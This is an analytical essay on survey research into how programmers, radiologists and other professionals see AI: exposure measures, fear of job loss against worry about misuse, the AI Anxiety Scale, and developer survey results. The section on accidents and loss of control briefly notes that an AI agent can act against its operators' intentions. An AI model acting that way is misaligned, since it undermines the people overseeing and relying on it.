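# How professionals in AI-exposed fields see AI: fear of job loss and worry about misuse

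## Exposure to AI, threat to one's own job, and worry about how others use AI

Professionals whose work AI can partly do may fear that it will take over their own job, or worry about what other people will do with it, such as forge a video, break into a hospital's computers, or approve a scan report that nobody read. Researchers have asked programmers, radiologists, lawyers, journalists and others about both concerns in surveys and long interviews, and companies that sell AI have added records of how their customers use it. The answers are easy to misread, because someone who says "AI worries me" may mean either concern, and because a fear of losing one's job can be well or badly founded. Judging whether that fear is well founded requires some measure of how much of the job AI can do, which economists call *AI exposure*.

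### How researchers measure exposure

Most exposure measures start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The 2023 version lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For example, an acute care nurse's tasks include setting up and monitoring ventilators and catheters, and a computer systems engineer's include watching a system for signs of trouble. Researchers rate tasks rather than whole jobs because AI may transform one part of a job and leave the rest alone. In teaching, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

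*Theoretical exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. The standard scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI. For each task, they asked whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text and code) could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would also take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score, called beta, is the average over its tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored the tasks separately. By these scores, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Occupations that rely more on programming and writing skills tended to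 score higher, while those that rely more on science and critical thinking tended to score lower.

The scores are rough. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. The choice to give half a point to tasks that need extra software, which nobody had yet built, matters even more. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the 2023 scores with different weights for those tasks. The number of US workers in occupations with exposure above one half is 5.5 million if the tasks count for nothing and 74.1 million if they count in full.

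*Observed exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is already doing, judged from usage data. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the measure in March 2026. They matched records of work-related Claude use to O\*NET tasks and gave each task a value $r_i$. It is zero unless the task turns up at least 100 times in the records and also has a theoretical score of at least 0.5. A task that passes both tests gets 1 if users hand it over entirely, 0.5 if they work through it together with Claude, and something in between for a mixture. The occupation's observed exposure is then the average weighted by $w_i$, the share of working time that each task takes:

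$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose a job has three tasks. The first takes up half the working day, a model alone could halve the time it takes, and people already delegate all of it to Claude. The second takes up 30% of the day, needs extra software, and people do it jointly with Claude. The third takes up the remaining 20%, and a model alone could halve the time it takes, but hardly anyone uses a model for it. Weighted by time, the job's theoretical exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85, and its observed exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

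The gap is often much wider for real occupations. In early 2026, computer and mathematical work had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps to the limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, authorising a drug refill has the top theoretical score, but they had never seen anyone use Claude for it.

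Computer programmers headed their list of single occupations, with 75% observed exposure, ahead of customer service representatives. One reason is that code is text, which a programmer produces at a computer and a language model can draft directly. The ranking also partly reflects who uses Claude. Computer and mathematical workers make up about 30% of respondents to the survey in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which is close to their share of Claude use, but only 4% of US employment. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Claude's records also miss a lawyer who relies on specialised legal software. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the same three researchers treat the two measures as complements, with observed use showing what workers are doing with AI and theoretical exposure showing what they could be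 doing.

Anthropic's June survey added a third way to measure exposure. About 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

None of these numbers forecasts job loss. A programmer who hands three quarters of the coding to AI would have the same exposure score whether they shipped three times as much software or their employer decided it needed fewer programmers.

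### Fear for one's job, and worry about what others do

*Displacement fear* is a worker's belief that AI will take over or shrink their own job. It differs from exposure, which is a score that an outsider gives to an occupation. The two tend to rise together but do not always match. Workers may also fear losing more than their income. In *What is Work For*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120% of their salary.

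*Second-order worry* is worry about harm from what other people or organisations do with AI, not from what AI can do in one's own job. The term is only a label for sorting answers, and most studies do not use it. They give respondents separate options for misinformation, privacy or bias, or sort free-text answers under their own headings.

Malicious use and careless use both come up repeatedly in these answers. *Malicious use* means using AI on purpose to harm, deceive, attack or oppress, as when a fraudster clones a voice. *Careless use* means relying on AI without the checks, skill or judgement that the task needs, as when a lawyer files AI-written citations without looking them up.

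Studies often use "misuse" for both intentional harm and incorrect use. Ananya Karanam of University College London sorted about 4,000 AI researchers' answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Few of those who mentioned misuse described who would do it or how. Karanam tried to separate "malicious use", defined as intentional harm, from "misuse", defined as incorrect or inappropriate use. But the sample answer for misuse is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds a lot like intentional harm. Percentages for "misuse" in different surveys therefore probably measure different things.

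*Worry for the profession* is concern about a field's juniors, skills, standing or standards, regardless of what happens to one's own job. A radiologist two years from retirement can feel it strongly without fearing displacement. Some surveys list it separately. ABA Journal's *Worries about impact of AI switch from fear of job losses* describes a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey of legal and other professionals in which 24% worried that overreliance on AI would hurt professional development and 14% worried about malicious use.

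### Sorting the worries

Most answers can be sorted by whether the harm comes from what AI can do or from how someone uses it, and by whether it affects the person answering or other people. Together, these two distinctions give four combinations. Jacobs's survey reflects the second distinction because it measures the threat workers see to their own jobs separately from their view of what AI will do to society.

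| | Harm to the person answering | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| **From what AI can do** | A programmer expects AI to write the code she is paid to write | AI puts office workers out of work across the economy |
| **From how someone uses AI** | A colleague submits AI-written code unchecked, and the programmer has to repair it | Someone spreads fake videos to sway an election |

Fear of job loss is in the top left, and second-order worry is in the bottom row. Both examples on the right resemble answers AI researchers gave in the University College London survey.

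Some worries combine fear of displacement with worry about misuse. Suppose a manager comes to believe that AI can do a support team's work, dismisses half the team, and discovers months later that it cannot. The manager's misjudgement caused the harm, so a worker's worry about this belongs at the bottom left, as a case of careless use. It is also displacement fear, because the worker expects to lose the job. Researchers who ask only "Are you afraid of losing your job to AI?" cannot distinguish this worker from one who thinks AI is better at the job. They would also need to ask, "Would you still be afraid if you were sure that AI could not do your work?"

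Reduced hiring of juniors is harder to classify. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company itself has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. A graduate's worry about this is displacement fear, or something very near it, although the graduate has no job yet to lose. A senior colleague with the same worry is worried for the profession. This second form seems to be common, since respondents to Anthropic's June survey worried more about other people's jobs than their own, and most about those of junior colleagues. Whether the harm comes from AI or from its users depends on why the firm is hiring fewer juniors. The worry goes in the top row, for harm from AI,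 if AI now does the work that juniors did, and in the bottom row, for harm from its users, if the firm has stopped training people it will need in ten years.

Workplace surveillance, such as using AI to score every call or keystroke, harms workers through how their employer chooses to use AI, even though their jobs may be safe. That puts it at the bottom left, with no fear of displacement. Whether it is malicious is debatable, since an employer may see it as quality control and a worker as oppression.

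A writer or programmer may object that a company took their work as training data without consent. This harm happens before anyone uses the finished system, so "use" is a slightly awkward word for it, and Karanam keeps training data apart from the worries about use for this reason. The complaint is still about what an organisation did, not about what AI can do, so it goes in the bottom row, on the left for the person whose work the company took and on the right for someone who objects on others' behalf. It can also add to the fear of displacement if the system then competes with the people whose work went into it.

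Worry about losing one's own skills fits this scheme least well. In interviews for *Concerns beyond accuracy of AI output*, from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, five developers worried that relying on AI would erode their own coding ability, and four separately raised job displacement. Deskilling is a harm that comes from using AI, but it is not second-order worry when developers fear it from their own use. If they worry about the next generation's skills instead, that is worry for the profession.

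The sorting applies to answers, and the same person can have more than one kind of worry. Clearer Thinking, a research and education group, asked Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns about AI. All the concerns correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, and a single factor, roughly a person's overall worry about AI, accounted for about half of the variation. Many people who fear for their jobs will therefore also worry about misuse, because they are worried about AI in general.

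### Accidents and loss of control

Some worries about AI don't involve misuse. A well-tested system can miss a tumour, and an AI agent can act against its operators' intentions, even when everyone involved is careful and means well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, classifies unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions", separate from malicious use, and puts labour-market effects in a third group, systemic risks.

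The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Policing users does not fix a system that fails even when people use it carefully. The distinction also affects how to read surveys, since "I worry about AI making mistakes" may be a complaint about the technology or about the people who trust it. One incident can involve both. For example, a system may miss a tumour, which is a malfunction, and the radiologist may sign the report without looking at the scan, which is careless use. Worries about accidents and loss of control therefore fall outside the four combinations unless the respondent also blames someone's conduct.

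### Why programmers and radiologists

Programmers and radiologists make good test cases because both have heard for years that AI will replace them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, *AI Risk*, a post by Rad AI, which sells AI software for radiology, complains that every conversation still turns to whether radiologists and programmers will disappear.

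The exposure measures suit programming much better than radiology. Eloundou and colleagues treated the ability to handle images as an add-on to the language model, so a task that depends on reading a scan could score at most 0.5, and Claude's records don't cover the specialised software that hospitals buy. What radiologists say about AI therefore matters more. Researchers have surveyed both professions repeatedly, so we can see whether fear of replacement changed as the tools improved and the predictions of replacement did or did not come true.

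## How surveys measure fear of job loss and worry about misuse

Surveys of programmers or radiologists are comparable only if the researchers asked about the same thing, and often they did not. The closest thing to a common measure is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2019 after testing it in Taiwan. Respondents rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers add up the ratings, so totals run from 21 to 147. Wang and Wang sorted the statements into four groups.

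| Group | Number of statements | What respondents say they are afraid of |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning how AI works or how to use it, taking a course on it, failing to keep up with it |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI replacing people, humanlike robots taking jobs, AI replacing jobs; also people becoming dependent or lazy, and losing some of one's own reasoning ability |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse of AI, various unnamed problems, AI malfunctioning out of control, robots becoming independent |
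| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike AI, which respondents find creepy, intimidating or frightening for no clear reason |

Despite its name, the job-replacement score is an imperfect measure of displacement fear, because only half of its statements are about replacement and none mentions the respondent's own job. A judge with a lifetime appointment who expects AI to replace call-centre workers could give all three replacement statements the top rating without fearing for her own position.

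Only one of the 21 statements is about misuse. It does not separate malicious use from careless use, and two of the statements grouped with it are about malfunction and loss of control.

### The odd name "sociotechnical blindness"

The name comes from *AI Anxiety*, a 2017 essay in which Johnson and Verdicchio called people sociotechnically blind if they think only about AI programs and forget the people and institutions that build, run and maintain them. Their example is someone who imagines trading bots taking over the world's stock exchanges and continuing to trade after no human is left who wants to make money. They thought this mistake lay behind much of the fear that AI will escape human control. They saw good reasons to be anxious about AI, but thought the anxiety should be directed at the people who invest in it and decide where to install it and when it has been tested enough.

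The scale uses "sociotechnical blindness", originally a term for the mistake of forgetting the people involved in AI systems, as the name of a fear. The term fits the statement about robots becoming independent fairly well, but it fits the misuse statement badly, because anyone who worries about misuse is thinking about those people.

Later researchers have read the name in other ways. Kahraman, Yüceler Kaçmaz and Akutay (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, which pools earlier studies, take it to mean people's lack of knowledge of AI applications. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings. Neither description mentions misuse, although this is the only part of the scale that covers it.

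### Whether the answers form separate worries

Researchers use *factor analysis* to check whether a set of statements measures one worry or several. They assume each person has a hidden level of each worry, and that each rating reflects one of those levels plus some noise. A statement's *loading*, written $\lambda$, is the strength of the link between its rating and the hidden worry. If two statements reflect the same worry, their ratings should correlate at $\lambda_1 \lambda_2$. If they reflect two different worries that correlate at $\varphi$, their ratings should correlate at only $\lambda_1 \varphi \lambda_2$. Researchers can either look for the grouping that best explains the correlations (exploratory analysis) or fix the groups beforehand and check how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones (confirmatory analysis).

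Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, ran a confirmatory analysis on the answers of 3,270 adults in Germany. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect match, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. A model with Wang and Wang's four groups scored 0.955, while a model with a single general fear of AI scored 0.666, a very poor fit. Turkish and Persian versions of the scale also produced the four groups.

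People's answers therefore do separate into different worries, but the two that matter most here, job replacement and sociotechnical blindness (the group that includes misuse), are closely related. Their scores correlated at 0.86, the highest figure for any pair of groups. Correcting for the noise in each score (dividing by 0.94, the reliability of both) raises this to about 0.91. The statement about AI replacing jobs has a loading of 0.90 and the one about misuse 0.85, so the model predicts a correlation of roughly 0.90 × 0.91 × 0.85 = 0.70 between them. This is only slightly lower than the 0.81 it predicts for two statements about replacement, both with loadings of 0.90. Hajek and colleagues compared a four-group model with a one-group model, but they did not test a three-group model that merges job replacement and sociotechnical blindness, which would show whether Germans hold these as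 two separate worries.

Part of the overlap may come from the format. All 21 statements are negative, so someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will score high on every group of statements. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, criticise the scale for covering only negative impressions of AI. They describe an alternative in which half the statements are positive, partly to offset this tendency.

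*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) divides the subject more finely. The study gave 1,151 adults in Turkey 63 statements adapted from several existing scales and found nine dimensions. Seven are fears or suspicions: general AI anxiety, technophobia, discomfort in dealing with AI, fear of an AI revolt, job-replacement anxiety, sociotechnical blindness and "technoparanoia". The other two are confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI. Technoparanoia covers misuse, surveillance and control, while sociotechnical blindness here means the sense that people overlook AI's effects on society. On a scale from 1 to 5, technoparanoia averaged 3.39 and job-replacement anxiety 2.88. The two sets of statements differ, so this is only weak evidence that respondents worried more about misuse than about jobs.

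The published article has a placeholder where its table of correlations should be, and its text gives only one correlation for job-replacement anxiety, 0.417 with fear of an AI revolt. That figure comes last in a list of the strongest correlations, so job-replacement anxiety was probably even less closely tied to technoparanoia and sociotechnical blindness. The 0.86 in Germany is much higher, and I think the difference comes more from the survey statements than from the countries.

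Most of the German statements begin with "I am afraid that", whereas a typical Turkish one is a prediction that AI will cause widespread job losses, which people can believe without being afraid.

Uğur and Dursun also tested which dimensions are associated with general AI anxiety. Sociotechnical blindness and technoparanoia had standardised weights of 0.36 and 0.35, while job-replacement anxiety had a weight of only 0.14. These weights warrant caution because the regression figures are inconsistent. With ten predictors and 1,151 people, the 51% of variation they report as explained implies an F statistic of about 120, but they report 46.

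In *Development and Validation of the Scale for Artificial Intelligence Anxiety*, Mukherjee, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 881 adults in India 20 statements and found a different division, between threats to individual well-being and threats to collective well-being. The statements about jobs fell into the individual group, as did those about deepfakes and constant surveillance. Cybercrime, political manipulation and terrorism fell into the collective group. The division is roughly between harm to oneself and harm to others, and misuse appears in both groups. This result is also shaky, because anxiety about AI replacing the human workforce has a loading of −0.80 on the individual group, while unease about job insecurity has a loading of +0.80. Taken literally, these loadings mean that one fear tends to fall as the other rises, yet Mukherjee and colleagues add them together.

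### What a total score loses

Suppose a translator is losing work to AI, and a hospital's security manager thinks her job is safe but expects criminals to use AI against the hospital. Both rate the 21 statements, and for simplicity each gives the same rating to every statement within a group.

| | Learning | Job replacement | Sociotechnical blindness | AI configuration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
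| Translator | 8 × 2 = 16 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 68 |
| Security manager | 8 × 2 = 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 4 × 7 = 28 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 68 |

Both totals are just under the German average of 69.6, so if a researcher publishes only totals, both people appear to have average anxiety. Retraining might help the translator, who fears job loss, but not the manager, who wants better defences against misuse. If the translator avoids AI and the manager uses it every day, a study that compares total scores with AI use will find no connection, even if fear of job loss does discourage people from using AI.

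Publishing the four group scores solves most but not all of this problem. A score of 16 for sociotechnical blindness can come from someone who rates misuse 7 and the other three statements 3 each, or from someone who rates misuse 1 and the others 5 each. The misuse rating also has very little effect on the total score. Raising it from 1 to 7 adds 6 points, and the standard deviation of the total in Germany was 32.6.

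Scores from two studies show how surveys can mislead about fear of job loss. Retired people in the German sample averaged 75.0 and full-time employees 65.9, although the retired have no job to lose. In a study by Kahraman and colleagues, 402 family physicians in Turkey averaged 21.5 on job replacement and 19.0 on sociotechnical blindness. Job replacement scored higher only because it has more statements. The average rating per statement was 3.6 for job replacement, below the neutral midpoint of 4, and 4.7 for sociotechnical blindness, above it.

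Kahraman and colleagues also pooled totals from five studies of health workers and found a mean of 59.26. Three of the studies used a 16-statement version of the scale and two used the full 21, so the mean is not a score on either version. Some researchers drop misuse altogether. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* keeps five statements, all from the learning and job-replacement groups, and still calls the result AI anxiety.

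### How the wording and format change the answer

Most surveys of professionals have room for only one or two questions about AI and jobs, and small changes in those questions can greatly affect the results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* analysed answers from 125 medical students who ranked radiology among their top three career choices. Of these students, 31.2% agreed that AI will replace radiologists in their lifetime, and nearly 50% agreed that it will reduce the number of radiologists needed. The same students answered both questions, so the gap is not due to a difference in who took part. Both percentages include students who only "somewhat" agreed.

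Surveys need to ask separately about the future of a profession and about the respondent's own job. In *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, 29.9% of 3,666 residents (doctors training as radiologists) agreed that AI will reduce the demand for radiologists, and the researchers treated this as the residents' perception of AI replacing them. But a resident who expects demand to fall by a tenth may think her own risk is small. If 3% of radiologists retire each year, hospitals could shed a tenth of them in about four years without dismissing anyone, although leaving posts unfilled would hurt people looking for a first job. In Anthropic's June survey, respondents worried more about other people's jobs than about their own, so people will probably report more fear when asked about "jobs" in general than about "your job".

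Answers also depend on the time period a question covers. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 5% chance in any given year that AI will take over her job. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and over a forty-year career it is 87%. With the same belief, she could answer "no" to a question about next year, hesitate over one about the next decade, and say "yes" to one about her lifetime. An older colleague who plans to retire in five years would take the ten-year question to be about other people's jobs.

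Some surveys ask respondents to rate every risk, and others ask them to choose the three that matter most. In its Public Record survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic had people rank their top three hopes for AI. Choosing three shows people's priorities but not how strongly they feel. A radiologist who rates missed tumours, liability and data leaks at 7 and her own job at 6 counts as afraid for her job in a rating survey but not in a pick-three survey. A colleague who is hardly worried about anything must still pick three risks, and may pick job loss.

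The question format also affects how the worries seem to be related. Clearer Thinking found that its 16 concerns were all positively correlated. If people had to choose exactly three of the 16, and each was equally popular, the average correlation between any two choices would be −1/15, because choosing one concern leaves fewer choices for the others. A researcher could then conclude that people who fear for their jobs care less about misuse, when the negative correlation came from the question format.

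A list also limits respondents to the concerns its makers thought of. Mukherjee and colleagues started with 74 statements and kept only the 20 that all three expert raters scored at least 4 out of 5. An open question avoids this limit, but it records only what comes to mind first, and its wording still influences the answers. For *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak (2025) asked academics in Saudi Arabia what concerned them about using AI tools to write research papers, then turned the answers into a new scale that shares only its name with Wang and Wang's. Its four groups are inaccurate results, plagiarism, missing guidelines and the loss of research skills. Job loss is not included, perhaps only because nobody had asked about jobs.

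### What a low response rate can hide

A survey measures only the people who answer it, however well its questions are worded. In the 2019 survey reported in *An international survey on AI in radiology* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021), about 38% of the 1,041 respondents feared replacement. The response rate was near 4%, which implies that about 25,000 invited people did not answer.

The usual margin of error for 1,041 people is about 3 percentage points either way, but it assumes that they are a random sample. Without that assumption, the true share $P$ depends on the response rate $r$, the share afraid among those who answered, $p$, and the share afraid among those who did not, $q$:

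$$P = r\,p + (1 - r)\,q = 0.04 \times 0.38 + 0.96\,q$$

Respondents who reported fear make up only 1.5% of the people invited to take the survey. The true share is therefore 1.5% if no one else was afraid and 97.5% if everyone else was. Neither extreme is plausible, so it is more useful to ask what happens if fear makes people somewhat more or less likely to answer. If people who are afraid answer $k$ times as often as people who are not, the odds of fear among respondents are $k$ times the true odds. The observed odds are 0.38/0.62 = 0.61, so the true odds are 0.61/$k$.

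| Assumption about who answers | True share afraid |
|---|---|
| Afraid and unafraid equally likely to answer | 38% |
| Afraid one and a half times as likely | 29% |
| Afraid twice as likely | 23% |
| Afraid half as likely | 55% |

Small differences in response rates are enough to produce these shifts. In the third row, 6.5% of people who are afraid respond, compared with 3.2% of those who aren't, so more than 90% of both groups don't. A larger sample would not help if the proportions of afraid and unafraid respondents stayed the same.

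It is uncertain whether self-selection makes surveys overstate or understate fear. Radiologists who are afraid of AI may be keen to answer a survey about it, but so may enthusiasts. Hajek and colleagues suspect that online panels underrepresent people who fear new technology, which would make their own averages too low. They sent 28,886 invitations and received 3,272 completed questionnaires, about 11%. Because their questionnaire was mostly about health and well-being, interest in AI is less likely to have led people to respond.

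Researchers often check for this problem by comparing respondents with everyone they invited. Gnambs and colleagues invited 4,000 members of a German panel, and 27% took part. Gender, age and employment differed by at most 5% between the two groups, and they concluded that non-response was not systematic. This check is useful, but it cannot detect whether people of the same age, sex and employment status feel differently about AI. A short follow-up with people who did not answer would be more informative. If 100 of the 25,000, chosen at random, all answered a single question about fear of replacement, the result would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, a narrower range than in the table.

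## Surveys of software developers

The largest surveys of software developers are online questionnaires that anyone who writes code can answer. They gather thousands or tens of thousands of responses, all from people who chose to take part. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run the best-known one every year since 2011 and has included AI tools in it since 2023. It promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it.

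### Whether AI threatens "your current job"

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that the share of survey respondents who said AI was not a threat to their current job fell from 68% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. In 2025, 15.0% said it was a threat and 21.3% were not sure.

The 15% covers only fear of losing a current job to AI, so it probably understates how many developers worry about the rest of their careers. It also does not include the worries of students who don't have a job.

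Stack Overflow's later *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives different figures for the same two years. The share answering no rises from 57.9% to 63.6%, and the share answering yes stays at 15.0%. The most likely explanation is that the rise compares learners in one year with all respondents in the next. The figures appear in a passage about people learning to code, and 57.9% is believable for learners, who have more reason to feel insecure than people with jobs. But 63.6% matches the 64% that Stack Overflow had already published for all respondents in 2025. If this explanation is right, the fall from 68% to 64% is the figure to trust.

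On that reading, the figures also allow a rough check on whether the fall came from a change in who answered. If 58% of learners and 69% of everyone else saw no threat in 2024, learners made up about 9% of respondents that year, close to their 8% share in 2025. If nobody changed their mind, learners would have had to make up about 45% of respondents to bring the total down to 64%. An influx of learners can't explain the fall, but other changes in who answered could, such as more answers from people at companies that had recently cut staff.

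### What Stack Overflow published in 2026

Stack Overflow released its next results, from 30,903 responses, on 6 October 2026. Neither the overview, Stack Overflow (2026), nor the announcement, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports an answer to the threat question, but they do report how developers feel about AI tools and their work.

| Subject of the question | People who answered | Result |
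|---|---|---|
| Happiness at work | 18,876 | 33% not happy, 45% "complacent", 22% happy |
| Attitude to using AI tools at work | 14,428 | 62% favourable, 22% unfavourable, the rest neutral or unsure |
| Trust in AI output | 14,304 | 48% trust it when they can easily verify it |

Fewer than half of the survey respondents answered the two questions about AI. The others may have been bored or had no use for AI, but the totals don't show why they skipped the questions.

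The survey found that 33% of developers were unhappy at work and 62% were favourable to AI, but these totals don't show how much the two groups overlap. About 38% of respondents were not favourable to AI, so all of the unhappy developers could belong to that group, or none of them. The totals also don't show that AI caused the unhappiness. Stack Overflow links it to innovation and uncertainty in general, and a developer can be unhappy at work because of a bad manager or a long commute.

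The 62% can't substitute for the missing threat figure either. Favourable attitudes fell 12 points, from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, while the share seeing no threat fell by only 4 points. One reason may be that developers who have to fix a tool's mistakes have good reason both to dislike it and to think it won't replace them. In Stack Overflow (2025), 66% of respondents had run into AI solutions that were almost right but not quite, and 45% found that debugging AI-written code took more time. As the tools improve, developers may come to like them more and also fear them more. The small recovery in favourable attitudes since 2025 is therefore compatible with rising, falling or unchanged fear.

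The trust figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025, and calls this a huge increase. The 2025 question offered degrees of trust and distrust, while the 2026 question offered conditions, such as trusting AI "for low-risk work tasks only". The 87% includes everyone who chose a condition under which they would trust it. A developer who checks everything might have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. The question about AI use also changed, and the 2026 survey no longer asked whether respondents were professional developers, as Our World in Data points out.

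In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers to imagine a future in which AI can do most coding tasks, and to choose when they would still want another person's help. Three quarters chose "When I don't trust AI's answers", 62% chose ethical or security concerns about code, and only 4.3% thought they would no longer need people at all. Most developers, then, expect to keep needing colleagues, but this doesn't show how many colleagues employers will keep paying.

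### Web developers rank the risks of AI

The State of Web Dev AI survey covers more of the worries that go beyond respondents' own jobs. Sacha Greif, who also runs the long-standing State of JavaScript survey, held it for the second time in early 2026, and 7,258 developers answered. Greif's *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026) reports that the average share of respondents' code written by AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 54%. The survey's own introduction, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), gives the later figure as 56%. The share of respondents who use AI "constantly" to generate code or refactor it (restructure it without changing what it does) rose from 11% to 21%.

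Part of that jump may come from a change in who answered. In the introduction, Greif warns that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. If, for example, heavy users let AI write 80% of their code and light users 15%, an average of 28% means a fifth of respondents are heavy users, and an average of 54% means three fifths are. The heavy users' share could have tripled because light users changed their habits or because they stopped answering. Changed habits surely explain most of the increase. Stack Overflow found that the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 31% of respondents in its 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Still, the exact size of the increase depends on comparing two different groups of volunteers.

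Greif asked respondents how far they agreed that "AI tools are a threat to my job security", and he takes the answers to mean that developers are well aware of the threat. He also asked which general AI risks and issues concerned them most, and job displacement came first. In a June conference talk, *The State of AI for Web Development*, Greif (2026) described job insecurity as increasing.

The podcast hosts Bos and Tolinski (2026) went through the ranking in *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*. Military use of AI came second with 45% and environmental impact third with 40%, followed by the spread of low-quality AI content and harm to people's own thinking. Job displacement came first, so it must have drawn more than 45%. The top three add up to more than 130%, so respondents could choose several risks, and at least 15% must have chosen two or more of these three.

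This ranking does not show that developers worry more about jobs than about misuse, because job displacement was a single option while worries about how people use AI were split across several. A single option called "harmful uses of AI", covering both use by armies and large volumes of junk content, might well have come first. Developers who chose "job displacement" from a list of general risks also may not have been worried about their own jobs.

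Greif notes that respondents filled in the survey while the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news, and thinks this helps explain the high level of worry about military use. That seems right, though the worry can still be sincere, because news also tells people about things that deserve their concern. A lower figure in 2027 could therefore reflect less news coverage rather than a change of view about AI in war.

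The share of respondents worried about environmental impact, the third-placed risk, depends heavily on who was asked. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a developer's blog post about the results, reports that 58% of women and non-binary respondents worried about it, against 37% of men. The overall figure was 40%, so women and non-binary people can have been only about one respondent in seven. If they had been half, the overall figure would have been about 47%, higher than the published figure for military use, although that figure might have changed too.

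CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement* reports that some respondents objected to AI tools, particularly image generators, on ethical grounds because of training data taken from copyrighted work. In the same group, 74% called AI tools integral to their workflow and 64% felt more productive with them. In the terms used earlier, the objection to image generators is a second-order worry on other people's behalf.

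The same objection seems to apply to code, since programmers wrote the material that coding models learned from. Stack Overflow complains that AI tools use its members' answers without always crediting them. Developers may single out images because programmers have long shared code and copied each other's answers, while illustrators sell each picture. It may also be easier to give up a tool that one's job does not require. In this survey, 90% of respondents used AI to generate code and 37% used it to generate images, by Bos and Tolinski's reading of the charts. Probably few respondents objected, since the hosts call ethical concerns "a little blip" in the list of pain points.

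### Career prospects and control over the work

Devographics, the group behind Greif's surveys, also runs a general survey of developers' lives, which included AI for the first time in 2026. People had no special AI-related reason to answer it, so it should suffer less from the bias that Greif describes. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) had 5,463 respondents between 5 July and 5 September.

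Their view of AI was much less favourable than Stack Overflow's figures suggest. The overview gives 49% positive and 42% negative, but the counts in its chart come to 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral, so the published 42% looks slightly too high. Even 39% is nearly twice the 22% who were unfavourable in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey.

The two surveys differ in their questions as well as their samples. Stack Overflow asked about using AI tools at work, while Devographics asked for an "overall opinion regarding AI". Someone who finds a coding assistant useful but dislikes what AI is doing to elections, art or the climate would answer the first question favourably and the second negatively. If many developers feel this way, a question about tools will miss most second-order worry. This is one possible explanation for the gap between the surveys, and asking the same people both questions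 would be a much better test.

Devographics also asked respondents how likely they thought it was that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% thought it somewhat or very likely and 50% thought it somewhat or very unlikely. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 15% saw AI as a threat to their current job. One would expect the Devographics figure to be higher because its question covers the next five years and every cause, including outsourcing, a recession or bad health as well as AI.

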